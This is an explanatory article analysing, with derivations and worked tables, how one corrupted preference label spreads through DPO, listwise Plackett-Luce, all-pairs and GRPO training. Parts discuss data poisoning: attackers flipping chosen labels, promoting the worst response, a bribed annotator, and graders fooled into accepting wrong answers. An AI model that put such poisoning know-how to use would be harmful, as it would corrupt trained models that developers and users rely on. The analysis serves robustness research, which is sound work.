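# How far one corrupted comparison spreads in listwise and groupwise preference training

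## What is a corrupted comparison, and which objectives tie responses together?

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgments about which of its responses are better. They give the model a prompt, sample two or more responses, and ask a person or another model which response is better. The recorded answer is a preference label, and a large training run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

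A corrupted comparison is a preference judgment that is wrong because of a mistake or deliberate tampering. An annotator might misread an answer or click the wrong button, or someone with access to the data might reverse labels to steer the trained model. Researchers call the mistakes label noise and the tampering poisoning.

How much harm one corrupted comparison does depends partly on the training objective, the formula that turns labels into changes to the model. Some objectives handle each pair of responses separately. Others compute the update for one response from the scores or rewards of several, so a mistake about one response can alter the training of responses that nobody misjudged. Tying responses together could make an error worse or dilute it among correct judgments, and determining which effect is larger requires working through the mathematics.

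### From labels to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older of the two standard recipes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe its usual form as three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on good example answers. They then collect preference labels on its responses and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a single number. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the reward for the language model's responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The language model in training is called "the policy", and the frozen starting copy is called "the reference policy".

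The reward model needs a rule that connects its numbers to people's choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If responses A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference matters. A gap of one point gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of two points gives 88%.

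Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a reward function can be rewritten in terms of the policy that is optimal for it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. So the policy can supply its own score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

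Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises drift. The score is positive when the policy has become more likely than the reference to produce the response. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the DPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big),$$

and lowering it raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. This is a pairwise objective: each term contains two responses and nothing else.

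### Lists, graphs and groups

Annotators often rank more than two responses at once, since this spreads the cost of reading the prompt, as Liu, Qin and colleagues noted in *LiPO* (2024). The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to such rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best of all K responses, then the best of those left, and so on. At each stage a response's chance of being the pick is its exponentiated score divided by the sum over everything still available, a rule known as softmax. With the responses numbered from best to worst,

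$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

Take three responses with scores 2, 1 and 0. The top response wins the opening stage with probability 0.67, the middle one then beats the last with probability 0.73, and the whole ranking has probability 0.49. Listwise DPO uses the negative logarithm of this product as its loss:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

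The listwise objective trains the policy to make the observed ranking likely. Its denominators tie the responses together, because the term for the top response contains every other score in the list.

With K = 2, the last stage has only one response to choose from and contributes a factor of 1, leaving $e^{s_1}/(e^{s_1}+e^{s_2})$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{s_1}$ gives $\sigma(s_1 - s_2)$, whose negative logarithm is the ordinary DPO loss. Pairwise DPO is therefore the two-response case of listwise DPO, and on complete rankings the two losses can handle an error differently only when there are three or more responses.

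Instead of using Plackett-Luce, a developer who holds a ranking can use the all-pairs decomposition, which splits the ranking into its K(K−1)/2 pairs and sums the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)})$ over them, where $i$ is the higher-ranked response in each pair. This loss is pairwise, although the data came as a list. Some objectives are harder to classify. LiPO-λ, the method that *LiPO* recommends, also sums over pairs, but it weights each pair by where its two members stand in the policy's current ordering of the whole list. LiPO-λ therefore counts as listwise, because the weight can change when a third response rises or falls.

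A comparison graph is a more general way to record many comparisons than a ranking. Its nodes are items and its edges are the comparisons between them. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a training objective called GraphDPO on such graphs in *Beyond Pairs*. For each prompt, they draw an arrow from each response to every response it beats, and the objective raises each response's softmax probability against those it beats. With a single arrow, the objective reduces to DPO, and a full chain represents a strict ranking. Tied responses get no arrow between them. The construction assumes transitivity, so if A beats B and B beats C, the graph also has an arrow from A to C. When nobody judged A against C directly, that arrow is an implied comparison.

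Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no ranking at all. It is a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The policy samples a group of G responses to one question, 64 in the paper's own training run, and a reward model scores each of them. Standard reinforcement learning would train a second network to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, and gives each response the advantage

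$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the response's own reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes responses with positive advantage more likely and responses with negative advantage less likely. In a group of four with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Every reward affects the mean and standard deviation, and therefore every advantage. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) analyses both this variant and the original. For the same four responses, Dr. GRPO gives advantages of 0.75 and −0.25, which still depend on every reward in the group, but only through the mean.

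### The forms one corruption can take

A single pair can be misordered in only one way, by swapping the winner and the loser. Most work on noisy or poisoned DPO studies this error, called a flipped pair.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, point out that a label flip has no unique counterpart in rankings, which can be wrong in many ways. They define two kinds of corruption. A near-tie corruption swaps the two neighbours in the ranking whose quality scores are closest, which imitates an annotator who cannot separate two similar answers. A top-rank corruption promotes a lower response to first place. Its extreme version moves the worst response to the top, which is presumably what an attacker would do to make the model favour a bad response. Each corrupts one ranking, but in a list of K responses the near-tie swap reverses one pair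 and the extreme top-rank corruption reverses K−1.

In a group, the corruption is a wrong reward. El Mansouri and colleagues separate false positives, where a bad response earns the reward, from false negatives, where a good response misses it. Their examples come from automatic graders. A language model judge may accept a wrong solution because it contains a persuasive phrase, and an answer checker may reject a correct fraction written in an unexpected form. When rewards are only 0 or 1, one false positive changes the bad response's standing against every other member of the group, though it reverses no pair. The bad response ties with the good ones instead of losing to them, and beats the other bad ones instead of tying with them.

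In a comparison graph, each edge is one judgment, but transitivity may turn a single edge that points the wrong way into several false implied comparisons. Implied comparisons can also fail when every label is honest. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) shows this with three people and three answers. One person ranks the answers C, A, B, another B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the pooled preferences form a cycle. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce that cycle, and a program that infers "A beats C" from the majority preferences for A over B and B over C contradicts the majority. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) splits comparison data into a part that a single global ranking explains and parts that are cyclic, which gives a way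 to measure how much of a dataset has this problem.

Honest error seems to be common, though there is no ground truth for preferences to measure it against. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flagged 125,334 of the 321,600 comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset of human preferences about dialogue, for an estimated noise rate of 38.97%. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) checked whether individual annotators scored similar prompts consistently. In PRISM, one of its datasets, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar-prompt pairs they rated. In another, PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. Inconsistency is weaker evidence of corruption than error is, since two similar prompts can deserve different scores. Still, these figures suggest that corruption is not rare.

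Honest errors and attacks also tend to affect different comparisons. Annotators disagree most on ambiguous prompts, where the two responses may be close in quality, but an attacker can choose which comparisons to corrupt. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study an adversary who can flip any pairs, up to a fixed number, and picks them to push the policy towards a target. The same number of flips can therefore do very different amounts of damage depending on whether they are random or chosen.

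### Four measures of spread

Most proofs and experiments on how far a corrupted comparison spreads rely on four measures. An objective may look robust on one measure and fragile on another.

1. The number of clean responses that receive a changed gradient. Clean responses are those in the list or group whose own judgments are correct. The gradient here is the slope of the loss with respect to a response's score, which sets how hard training pushes that score up or down. An isolated pair has no clean responses, because both members belong to the bad judgment, so pairwise training scores zero on this measure by construction.

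2. The size of the excess gradient, meaning the gradient from the corrupted label minus the gradient that the correct label would have given. For DPO with a log-linear policy, a simplified model that theorists use in place of a full network, Yang and colleagues state that one flip shifts the gradient by $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The shift is the same at every point in training, so a defender can compute its size beforehand without knowing which labels are bad.

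3. The number of pairs that end up reversed in the training signal, including implied comparisons. It is easy to count and needs no model. It also treats a reversed near-tie like a reversal of best and worst.

4. The change in the trained model. One can compare a model trained on corrupted data with a model trained on clean data, through the distance between their parameters or between their output distributions, and Yang and colleagues prove bounds on both. One can also test the corrupted model on clean data. Wu and colleagues do this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 when the model orders the responses exactly as the clean ranking does and −1 when it orders them exactly backwards.

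Users and developers care about the change in the trained model, which is also the hardest effect to predict from a formula. All responses share the network's parameters, so even a flipped pair under plain DPO has some effect on unrelated prompts. Later updates from correct labels may or may not undo that effect. A corruption that slightly affects every response in a list could change the final model less than one that strongly affects two. The gradient measures therefore describe how an error enters training, but only experiments can show how much of its effect remains.

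### One percent of what?

A claim that 1% corruption does a given amount of damage is hard to interpret without knowing what the percentage counts. It may count individual labels, whole rankings, annotators or pairs, and one of these units can correspond to many of another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, had annotators rank 4 to 9 responses per prompt and trained the reward model on all the resulting pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs.

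| | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in one ranking | 6 | 36 |
| Pairs reversed by swapping two neighbours | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs reversed by moving the last response to first | 3 | 8 |
| Pairs reversed by turning the ranking upside down | 6 | 36 |

A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. Corrupting 1% of all pairs can therefore mean completely reversing 1% of the rankings, or swapping one pair of adjacent responses in each of 36% of them. Corrupting 1% of the rankings can flip anywhere from 1/36 of 1% of the pairs to the full 1%. Published work uses different units. Yang and colleagues count flipped pairs, while Wu and colleagues count the fraction of corrupted rankings, so their noise levels must be converted before they can be compared.

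The choice of unit can determine which objective looks better. Suppose an experimenter flips one pair for a pairwise method but corrupts one whole ranking for a listwise method. The listwise method then gets up to 36 times as many wrong orderings, so its worse result would reveal little about the loss. If the data were collected as rankings, the ranking is the fairer unit because both methods are then tested on the same human mistake, which appears as one wrong list in Plackett-Luce and as several wrong pairs in the all-pairs decomposition.

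The effect of a flipped pair also depends on how the loss is weighted. The InstructGPT team found that its reward model overfitted when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together and averaged their losses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that without averaging, prompts with more responses would contribute more to the total loss because they generate more pairs. With averaging, one flipped pair in a ranking of nine responses (36 pairs) carries a sixth of the weight of one in a ranking of four (6 pairs).

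For poisoning, the annotator may be the most realistic unit, since an attacker who gets hired or bribes a worker controls everything that person labels. The InstructGPT team used about 40 contractors and trained its reward model on 33,000 prompts. If the contractors had split the ranking evenly, each would have ranked responses to about 825 prompts. With 4 to 9 responses per prompt, that is about 5,000 to 30,000 pairs per contractor. The contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so one dishonest worker would not necessarily have stood out.

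Counting people also gives a different result from counting labels in groupwise training. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) applies GRPO to recommendation lists, where one possible reward is the share of survey responders who named an item. If a group contains a single hit, on an item that one of 40 responders named, the standard deviation of the rewards is tiny. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so the hit gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. This is a worst case, and the paper reports that training with such averaged rewards can work well in practice. With 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, the scaling stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant.

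## What does one wrong ranking do to the responses in its list?

An error in a ranking changes only some of the stage-by-stage choices in the Plackett-Luce model, so its reach depends on which scores enter those choices. The gradient of the loss shows exactly how far the error reaches in a single training step. The gradient results below are derived from the loss formulas, not measured.

### The gradient on each score

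Number the responses from best to worst as the label ranks them, and write $Z_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}$ for the softmax denominator at stage $k$. The listwise loss is then $\sum_k (\log Z_k - s_k)$, and its derivative with respect to the score of response $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = -1 + \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{e^{s_i}}{Z_k}.$$

Response $i$ competes at stages 1 to $i$ and wins stage $i$. Each fraction is the response's probability of winning one of those stages under the current scores, so the sum is its expected number of wins. The −1 subtracts its one win in the label.

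Training moves each score against its gradient. This movement, called the push, equals one minus the expected number of wins. A response that wins more often than expected from its score gets a positive push, which raises its score. The pushes in a list add up to zero, so training cannot raise one response's score without lowering others.

If four responses have equal scores, each remaining response has a 1/4 chance of winning the first stage, 1/3 the second, 1/2 the third and 1 the last. Every DPO run starts with equal scores, because the policy and the reference policy are identical and all scores are zero. The top response competes only once, so its push is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The second competes twice, so its push is 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 = 0.42. The third gets −0.08 and the last gets −1.08. The last response moves most because it loses three stages before winning the final one, where it is the only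 response left.

Developers have used both losses. The early Starling models used Plackett-Luce, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and InstructGPT used all pairs. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the all-pairs decomposition straightforward. Each pair pushes its winner up and its loser down by $\sigma(s_{\text{loser}} - s_{\text{winner}})$, the probability that the current scores give to the loser winning. When all scores are equal, this is 1/2 for every pair, so the four responses, from first to last, get total pushes of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

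### Two neighbours in the wrong order

The mildest error in a ranking swaps two neighbours. Suppose the correct ranking puts a response with score $a$ directly above one with score $b$, and let $R$ be the sum of the exponentiated scores of everything below them. The swap leaves most of the loss unchanged. Stages above the pair have both responses in their denominators whatever their order, and stages below the pair contain neither. At the pair's first stage, the denominator is $e^a + e^b + R$ in both orders. Only the next stage differs: its denominator is $e^b + R$ in the correct ranking and $e^a + R$ in the corrupted one. The swap therefore changes the loss by

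$$\log(e^a + R) - \log(e^b + R).$$

Wu and colleagues use this identity to show that, for any set of scores, the loss is highest when the ranking lists the responses from lowest score to highest. They build their robust loss on that result.

Differentiating the identity gives the excess gradient on every response in the list:

- Responses above the pair get no excess gradient.
- The response with score $a$ gets $e^a/(e^a+R)$, which pushes it down.
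- The response with score $b$ gets $-e^b/(e^b+R)$, which pushes it up.
- A response below the pair, with score $c$, gets $e^c\left[\frac{1}{e^a+R} - \frac{1}{e^b+R}\right]$.

When the pair is at the bottom of the list, $R$ is zero and the loss changes by $a - b$, the same change as flipping the label on an isolated pair. The effect weakens as more responses rank below the pair. If all scores are equal and $m$ responses rank below it, each member of the pair gets an excess gradient of size $1/(m+1)$, so swapping the top two of nine responses has an eighth of the effect of swapping the bottom two.

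A swap affects clean responses below the pair only when $a$ and $b$ differ. With scores of 1, 0, −1 and −2, swapping the top two pushes the first response down by an extra 0.84 and the second up by an extra 0.67. The downward push on the third and fourth shrinks by 0.13 and 0.05, because at the second stage of the corrupted ranking they lose to the stronger of the two swapped responses, which the current scores already predict.

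Under the all-pairs decomposition, swapping two neighbouring responses reverses one pair and leaves every other term unchanged. The swap's excess gradient has size 1 on each of the two responses, regardless of their position in the list or the scores, and is zero on all the others.

These sizes are hard to compare directly, since the all-pairs loss also produces larger gradients from correct rankings. The cosine between the correct and the corrupted gradient removes the difference in scale. It is 1 when both point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For four responses at equal scores:

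| Neighbours swapped | Plackett-Luce | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Second and third | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Third and fourth | 0.48 | 0.80 |

So Plackett-Luce is less sensitive than the all-pairs loss to a mistake in ordering the top two responses, but much more sensitive to a mistake in ordering the bottom two. A mistake at the top matters less because the first stage contains the most responses. Each of the top two had only a modest chance of winning that stage, and the gradient on each depends mostly on the rest of the list.

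Neither loss accounts for how much better one response is than its neighbour. Liu and colleagues note that a loss that uses only the order treats lists with quality labels (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49) identically. Their LiPO-λ multiplies each pair's term by the difference in $2^{\psi}$, where $\psi$ is the quality label. This gives a pair labelled 0.51 and 0.50 about 1% of the weight of a pair labelled 0.99 and 0.01, so an honest mistake about which of two nearly tied responses is better does little damage. LiPO-λ also weights pairs by their positions in the model's current ordering. This weight is about five times larger for first and second place than for third and fourth, the reverse of the Plackett-Luce pattern at equal scores. The quality weight does not protect against a corrupted label that gives a bad response a high quality value, because the weight then grows with the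 error in the label.

### The worst response in first place

Now let the correct ranking be A, B, C, D, and suppose the label moves D to the top, giving D, A, B, C. Three of the six pairs are now wrong (D against each of the others), and three are still right (A over B, A over C, B over C). At equal scores, the pushes are:

| Response | Correct Plackett-Luce push | Corrupted push | Excess, Plackett-Luce | Excess, all pairs |
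|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.42 | −0.33 | −1 |
| B | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.50 | −1 |
| C | −0.08 | −1.08 | −1.00 | −1 |
| D | −1.08 | 0.75 | +1.83 | +3 |

The excess columns show the corrupted push minus the correct push, which is the excess gradient with its sign reversed. The excess is nonzero for every response in the list. Among A, B and C, which are still in the correct order relative to one another, Plackett-Luce shifts C most because the corrupted ranking puts C last. The all-pairs loss shifts all three equally.

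The 1.83 follows from the neighbour identity. D reaches the top by passing C, then B, then A. The pair being swapped has zero, then one, then two responses below it, so the swaps contribute 1, 1/2 and 1/3. In a list of $K$ responses, moving the worst one to the top therefore gives it an excess push of $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/(K-1)$ under Plackett-Luce, and of $K-1$ under the all-pairs decomposition. With nine responses, these are 2.72 and 8.

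The cosines measure how far the error turns the whole update. They also cover two other training methods. One trains on a single pair from each ranking, the best and worst responses, and the other trains on isolated pairs that were never part of a list.

| Training signal | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | −0.23 | 0.28 |
| All pairs | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| Best against worst only | −0.50 | −0.50 |
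| Isolated pair, flipped | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With four responses, both losses that use the whole ranking produce an update that points partly away from the correct direction, even though half of the pairs are right. The three wrong pairs all contain D, so their effects on D's score add up. The effects of the right pairs partly cancel, because the pair with C raises B's score and the pair with A lowers it.

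One wrong ranking does less damage in a longer list. For the all-pairs loss, the cosine is $1 - 6/(K+1)$, which is zero at five responses and positive for longer lists. With nine responses, ranking the worst response first reverses 8 of the 36 pairs, and the 28 correct pairs are enough to keep the update pointing roughly the right way under either loss.

By contrast, training on only the best and worst responses uses none of the corrupted list's correct information about A and B. The correct list trains A over D, the corrupted list trains D over C, and the cosine stays at −0.5 however long the list is.

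The −1 for an isolated pair is hard to compare directly with the −0.23 for a list of four, because the pair contains only two responses. A developer could instead split the same four responses into two isolated pairs, A against D and B against C. If the first label is wrong and the second right, the combined cosine is 0, slightly better than the list's. By this count, ranking the four responses together lets the error spread somewhat, but not disastrously.

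The two listwise uses differ slightly more when the error is more severe. Completely reversing a ranking gives a cosine of −1 under the all-pairs loss, which treats top and bottom symmetrically. The cosine is −0.88 under Plackett-Luce, because it trains first and last place with different strengths.

All these cosines are in score space, where each response's score moves independently. In a real network, the cosines between parameter gradients would match them only if changing one score did not change the others and every score responded equally strongly to training. Responses to the same prompt often share wording, so their gradients overlap and some of the pushes will cancel or reinforce one another.

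### Promoting the worst or burying the best

When all responses have equal scores, moving the best response, A, to last place mirrors the previous example. A gets an excess push of −1.83, and the cosine is again −0.23. The symmetry disappears as the model learns the correct order.

Suppose the scores are far apart and in the right order, so that the highest-scoring response available at each stage almost surely wins. Consider the corrupted ranking D, A, B, C. D is ranked first instead of A, which pushes D up by about 1 and A down by about 1. The later stages add almost nothing, because A, B and C follow in the expected order. Promoting D therefore has the same effect as flipping the single pair A and D, and B and C barely move.

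In the corrupted ranking B, C, D, A, the response with by far the highest score is ranked last. A therefore stays available at every stage and loses to B, then C, then D. Each of these three stages pushes A down by about 1 and the winner up by about 1. In a list of $K$ responses, A would receive $K-1$ such pushes.

Under the all-pairs loss, by contrast, the two errors have equal effects. Ranking the worst response first or the best response last reverses all $K-1$ pairs that contain the moved response. Each reversed pair contributes an excess gradient of size 1, so the total on that response has size $K-1$ in either case.

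The table gives the size of the excess push on the moved response for a list of four, with equal gaps between neighbouring scores.

| Gap between neighbours | Plackett-Luce, worst promoted | Plackett-Luce, best buried | All pairs, either error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.36 | 2.80 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 2.98 | 3 |
| Very large | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The asymmetry therefore develops while the model is still far from certain about neighbouring responses. At a gap of 1, moving the best response to the bottom already affects that response twice as much as moving the worst response to the top affects the worst. As the gap grows, the excess also becomes concentrated on A. At a gap of 2, promoting D pushes A down by an extra 0.87, but B and C by only an extra 0.13 and 0.14.

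Once the model agrees with a correct ranking, that ranking produces only a small gradient, so a wrong ranking of the same list produces a much larger one. At a gap of 2, ranking the worst response first makes the whole list's gradient about 6.5 times as long as the correct ranking would under Plackett-Luce, and about 17 times as long under the all-pairs loss. Ranking the best response last makes it about 17 times as long under both.

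Wu and colleagues say top-rank errors are severe because the early stages of the Plackett-Luce likelihood dominate it. This explanation fits a model that has already learned the order, where the entire effect of a promotion comes from the first stage. It fits less well at the start of training, when D's excess push comes mainly from no longer being ranked last.

This asymmetry makes each poisoned ranking less effective under Plackett-Luce than under the all-pairs loss when an attacker wants to promote one bad response, but not when the attacker wants the model to abandon its best answers. Honest errors probably fall between these two cases, since an annotator who misses the main virtue of an excellent answer may place it anywhere in the list.

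### How hard one list can push

The loss on a corrupted ranking can grow without limit as the model becomes more confident, but the gradient in score space cannot. At stage $k$ the winner gets a push of $1 - p$, where $p$ was its probability of winning, and the other available responses share an equal downward push. The absolute values add up to $2(1-p)$, which is at most 2. The last stage contributes nothing, because its only candidate wins with probability 1. Adding the stages together gives

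$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}\right| \le 2(K-1).$$

The left side is the gradient's L1 norm. It comes arbitrarily close to the bound when the corrupted ranking places the best response last and the model is confident that it is best. Wu and colleagues prove a similar bound for the parameters of a log-linear policy, $2K$ times the largest feature length. Leaving out the last stage tightens the factor to $2(K-1)$.

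For the all-pairs loss, the maximum is twice the whole-number part of $K^2/4$. Each pair also contributes at most 2, and adding that limit over all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs gives $K(K-1)$. The maximum is lower because a response in the middle wins some pairs and loses others, so some of its contributions cancel. The maximum grows with the square of the list length, while the Plackett-Luce limit grows only in proportion to the length.

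| Largest L1 norm from one list | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 2 | 2 |
| Plackett-Luce, stages summed | 6 | 16 |
| All pairs, summed | 8 | 40 |
| All pairs, averaged | 1.33 | 1.11 |

The effect of a wrong ranking on the scores depends more on whether the loss is averaged than on the choice of model. If a developer averages the pair losses within each ranking, as the InstructGPT team did, even a completely reversed list of nine moves the scores by less in total than one flipped pair. With a Plackett-Luce loss averaged over its $K-1$ contested stages, the total movement has a limit of 2 at any list length. So a claim that listwise training "amplifies" errors may depend on whether the loss is averaged.

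The division has a limited effect when every list has the same length. It scales correct and corrupted gradients by the same constant, which acts like a change in the learning rate and doesn't move the minimum of the preference loss. It matters more when list lengths vary.

### What the coupling buys

A developer could avoid the Plackett-Luce coupling by splitting rankings into pairs, so the coupling needs a benefit to justify it. The best-established one is statistical efficiency, meaning how accurately one can estimate rewards from a given number of rankings. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two approaches. It assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features, as if one trained only the last layer of a reward model, and that annotators' rankings follow a Plackett-Luce model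 with the true rewards.

Under these assumptions, both estimators converge to the true parameters as the number of rankings $n$ grows. The full Plackett-Luce estimator has the smaller asymptotic variance, so its estimates scatter less around the truth when $n$ is large. This is because Plackett-Luce training maximises the actual likelihood of the ranking, while the all-pairs loss multiplies the probabilities of pairs as though they were independent, even though A must beat C if A beats B and B beats C in the same ranking.

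The finite-sample bounds in the same paper seem to favour the split, because the error bound for the full likelihood has a factor of $K^4$ under a square root and the bound for the pairs does not. Zhu and colleagues say this probably reflects a loose analysis rather than a real disadvantage, and their simulations support them. They drew three-dimensional features and true parameters at random and used 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine items. As the sample grew, the full likelihood had a smaller error than the pairs, and the gap was wider with nine items than with four.

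The theorem does not give the size of the advantage, but it can be derived for a simple case. Suppose many annotators rank the same $K$ responses, each response has its own free score, and all are truly equal in quality. Symmetry then reduces each estimator's variance to a constant divided by the number of rankings. The constant is $(K-1)/(K-H_K)$ for Plackett-Luce, where $H_K = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$, $4(K+1)/(3K)$ for all pairs, and $2(K-1)$ for one random pair from each ranking.

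| Use of each ranking | Variance, K = 4 | Variance, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| One random pair | 6.00 | 16.00 |
| All pairs | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| Plackett-Luce | 1.57 | 1.30 |

A developer who currently uses one pair per ranking would get nearly all the gain by adding the other pairs. Replacing the all-pairs loss with Plackett-Luce would then add little, since the all-pairs loss needs about 6.5% more rankings of four responses, or 14% more rankings of nine, to match it.

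A result from online learning also suggests that comparing more responses at once helps only if the label ranks several of them instead of just naming the winner. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) studies a learner that must find a nearly best item by repeatedly choosing a set of items and observing feedback. Larger sets do not improve the best achievable rate over pairs when the feedback names only the winner, but they do when it ranks the top few items.

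The efficiency advantage may be too small to notice in practice. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had a vision-language model rank images of a simulated robot arm's progress in groups of three, four or five. For each group size, they trained reward models with Plackett-Luce and with the all-pairs loss, using the same number of queries and the same sampling procedure. In two of three environments, one of these losses had the highest mean success rate among the preference-based methods, but neither won consistently. They also describe work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which a pair-splitting method outperformed Plackett-Luce on the same ranked feedback, although the theory favoured longer rankings.

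Longer lists may also introduce more errors. Zhu and colleagues cite advice against asking people to order more than seven options, and Katkuri and colleagues warn that larger groups may include images too similar to rank reliably. The dilution seen with nine responses assumes that only one is misplaced, which becomes less realistic as ranking gets harder.

The efficiency theorem does not protect against corruption. A Plackett-Luce model already allows for some wrong rankings. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for example, the worst response comes first about 3% of the time, and Zhu and colleagues' guarantee covers such errors at that rate. If an attacker puts the worst response first more often, the guarantee's assumption no longer holds, and maximum likelihood fits the attacker's rankings along with the rest.

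The equal-quality example also shows how much one such ranking changes the fitted scores, a measure that, unlike a single gradient, does not depend on whether the loss is a sum or an average. If one of $n$ rankings of four responses changes from A, B, C, D to D, A, B, C, then D's fitted score rises by about $2.87/n$ under Plackett-Luce and $3.00/n$ under all pairs. With nine responses, moving the last to first raises its score by about $3.52/n$ and $3.56/n$, respectively. These approximations hold for large $n$ and for responses of equal quality, where there is no asymmetry yet between promotion and burial. In that case, at least, the shared softmax needs somewhat fewer rankings than all pairs, and a wrong ranking adds almost no extra error.

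## How does one wrong reward change the rest of a group?

GRPO links the responses in a group through the mean and standard deviation of their rewards, rather than through a shared softmax. A wrong reward affects the other responses only by changing one or both of these numbers, which GRPO uses to compute each response's advantage. Training raises or lowers each response's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, so the advantage plays the same role as the push in a ranked list.

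### From one reward to every advantage

Suppose a grader adds an error $\Delta$ to the reward of response $j$ in a group of $G$ responses. The mean $\bar{r}$ moves by $\Delta/G$, and the variance changes from $s^2$ to

$$s_\Delta^2 = s^2 + \frac{\Delta}{G}\left[\left(1 - \frac{1}{G}\right)\Delta + 2\,(r_j - \bar{r})\right].$$

Each advantage is then the response's reward minus the new mean, divided by the new standard deviation.

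If a group contains eight responses to a hard question and all are wrong, every reward should be 0. Each reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect on training. If the grader mistakenly accepts one response, the mean becomes 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33. The accepted response gets an advantage of 0.875/0.33 = +2.65, which pushes the model strongly towards a wrong answer, and the other seven each get −0.125/0.33 = −0.38.

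Now suppose four of the eight responses are right. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so right responses get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. One false positive raises the mean to 0.625 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.484. The four right responses drop from +1 to +0.77, the three remaining wrong ones drop from −1 to −1.29, and the misjudged response rises from −1 to +0.77. The seven correctly judged responses keep the correct sign, and their advantages change by 0.23 or 0.29, compared with 1.77 for the misjudged response.

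The table shows the effect of one false positive in groups of eight. The cosine compares the corrupted update with the correct one, as it did for ranked lists.

| Right responses in the group | Advantage of each right response | Advantage of each other wrong response | Advantage of the misjudged response | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in group | 0 → −0.38 | 0 → +2.65 | no correct update |
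| 1 | 2.65 → 1.73 | −0.38 → −0.58 | −0.38 → +1.73 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1 → 0.77 | −1 → −1.29 | −1 → +0.77 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.38 → 0 | none in group | −2.65 → 0 | no corrupted update |

In a mixed group, the update still points mostly in the right direction. The damage is worst at the two ends of the table, where one error creates an update when there should be none or erases a useful one. False negatives follow the same pattern in reverse. If all eight responses are right and the grader rejects one, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. If only one response is right and the grader rejects it, all eight advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

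All-wrong groups are common on hard questions. If a grader independently accepts just 5% of wrong responses, about a third of all-wrong groups of eight will contain at least one false positive. *DAPO*, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every response has the same reward, but it would keep groups with a false positive because their rewards differ.

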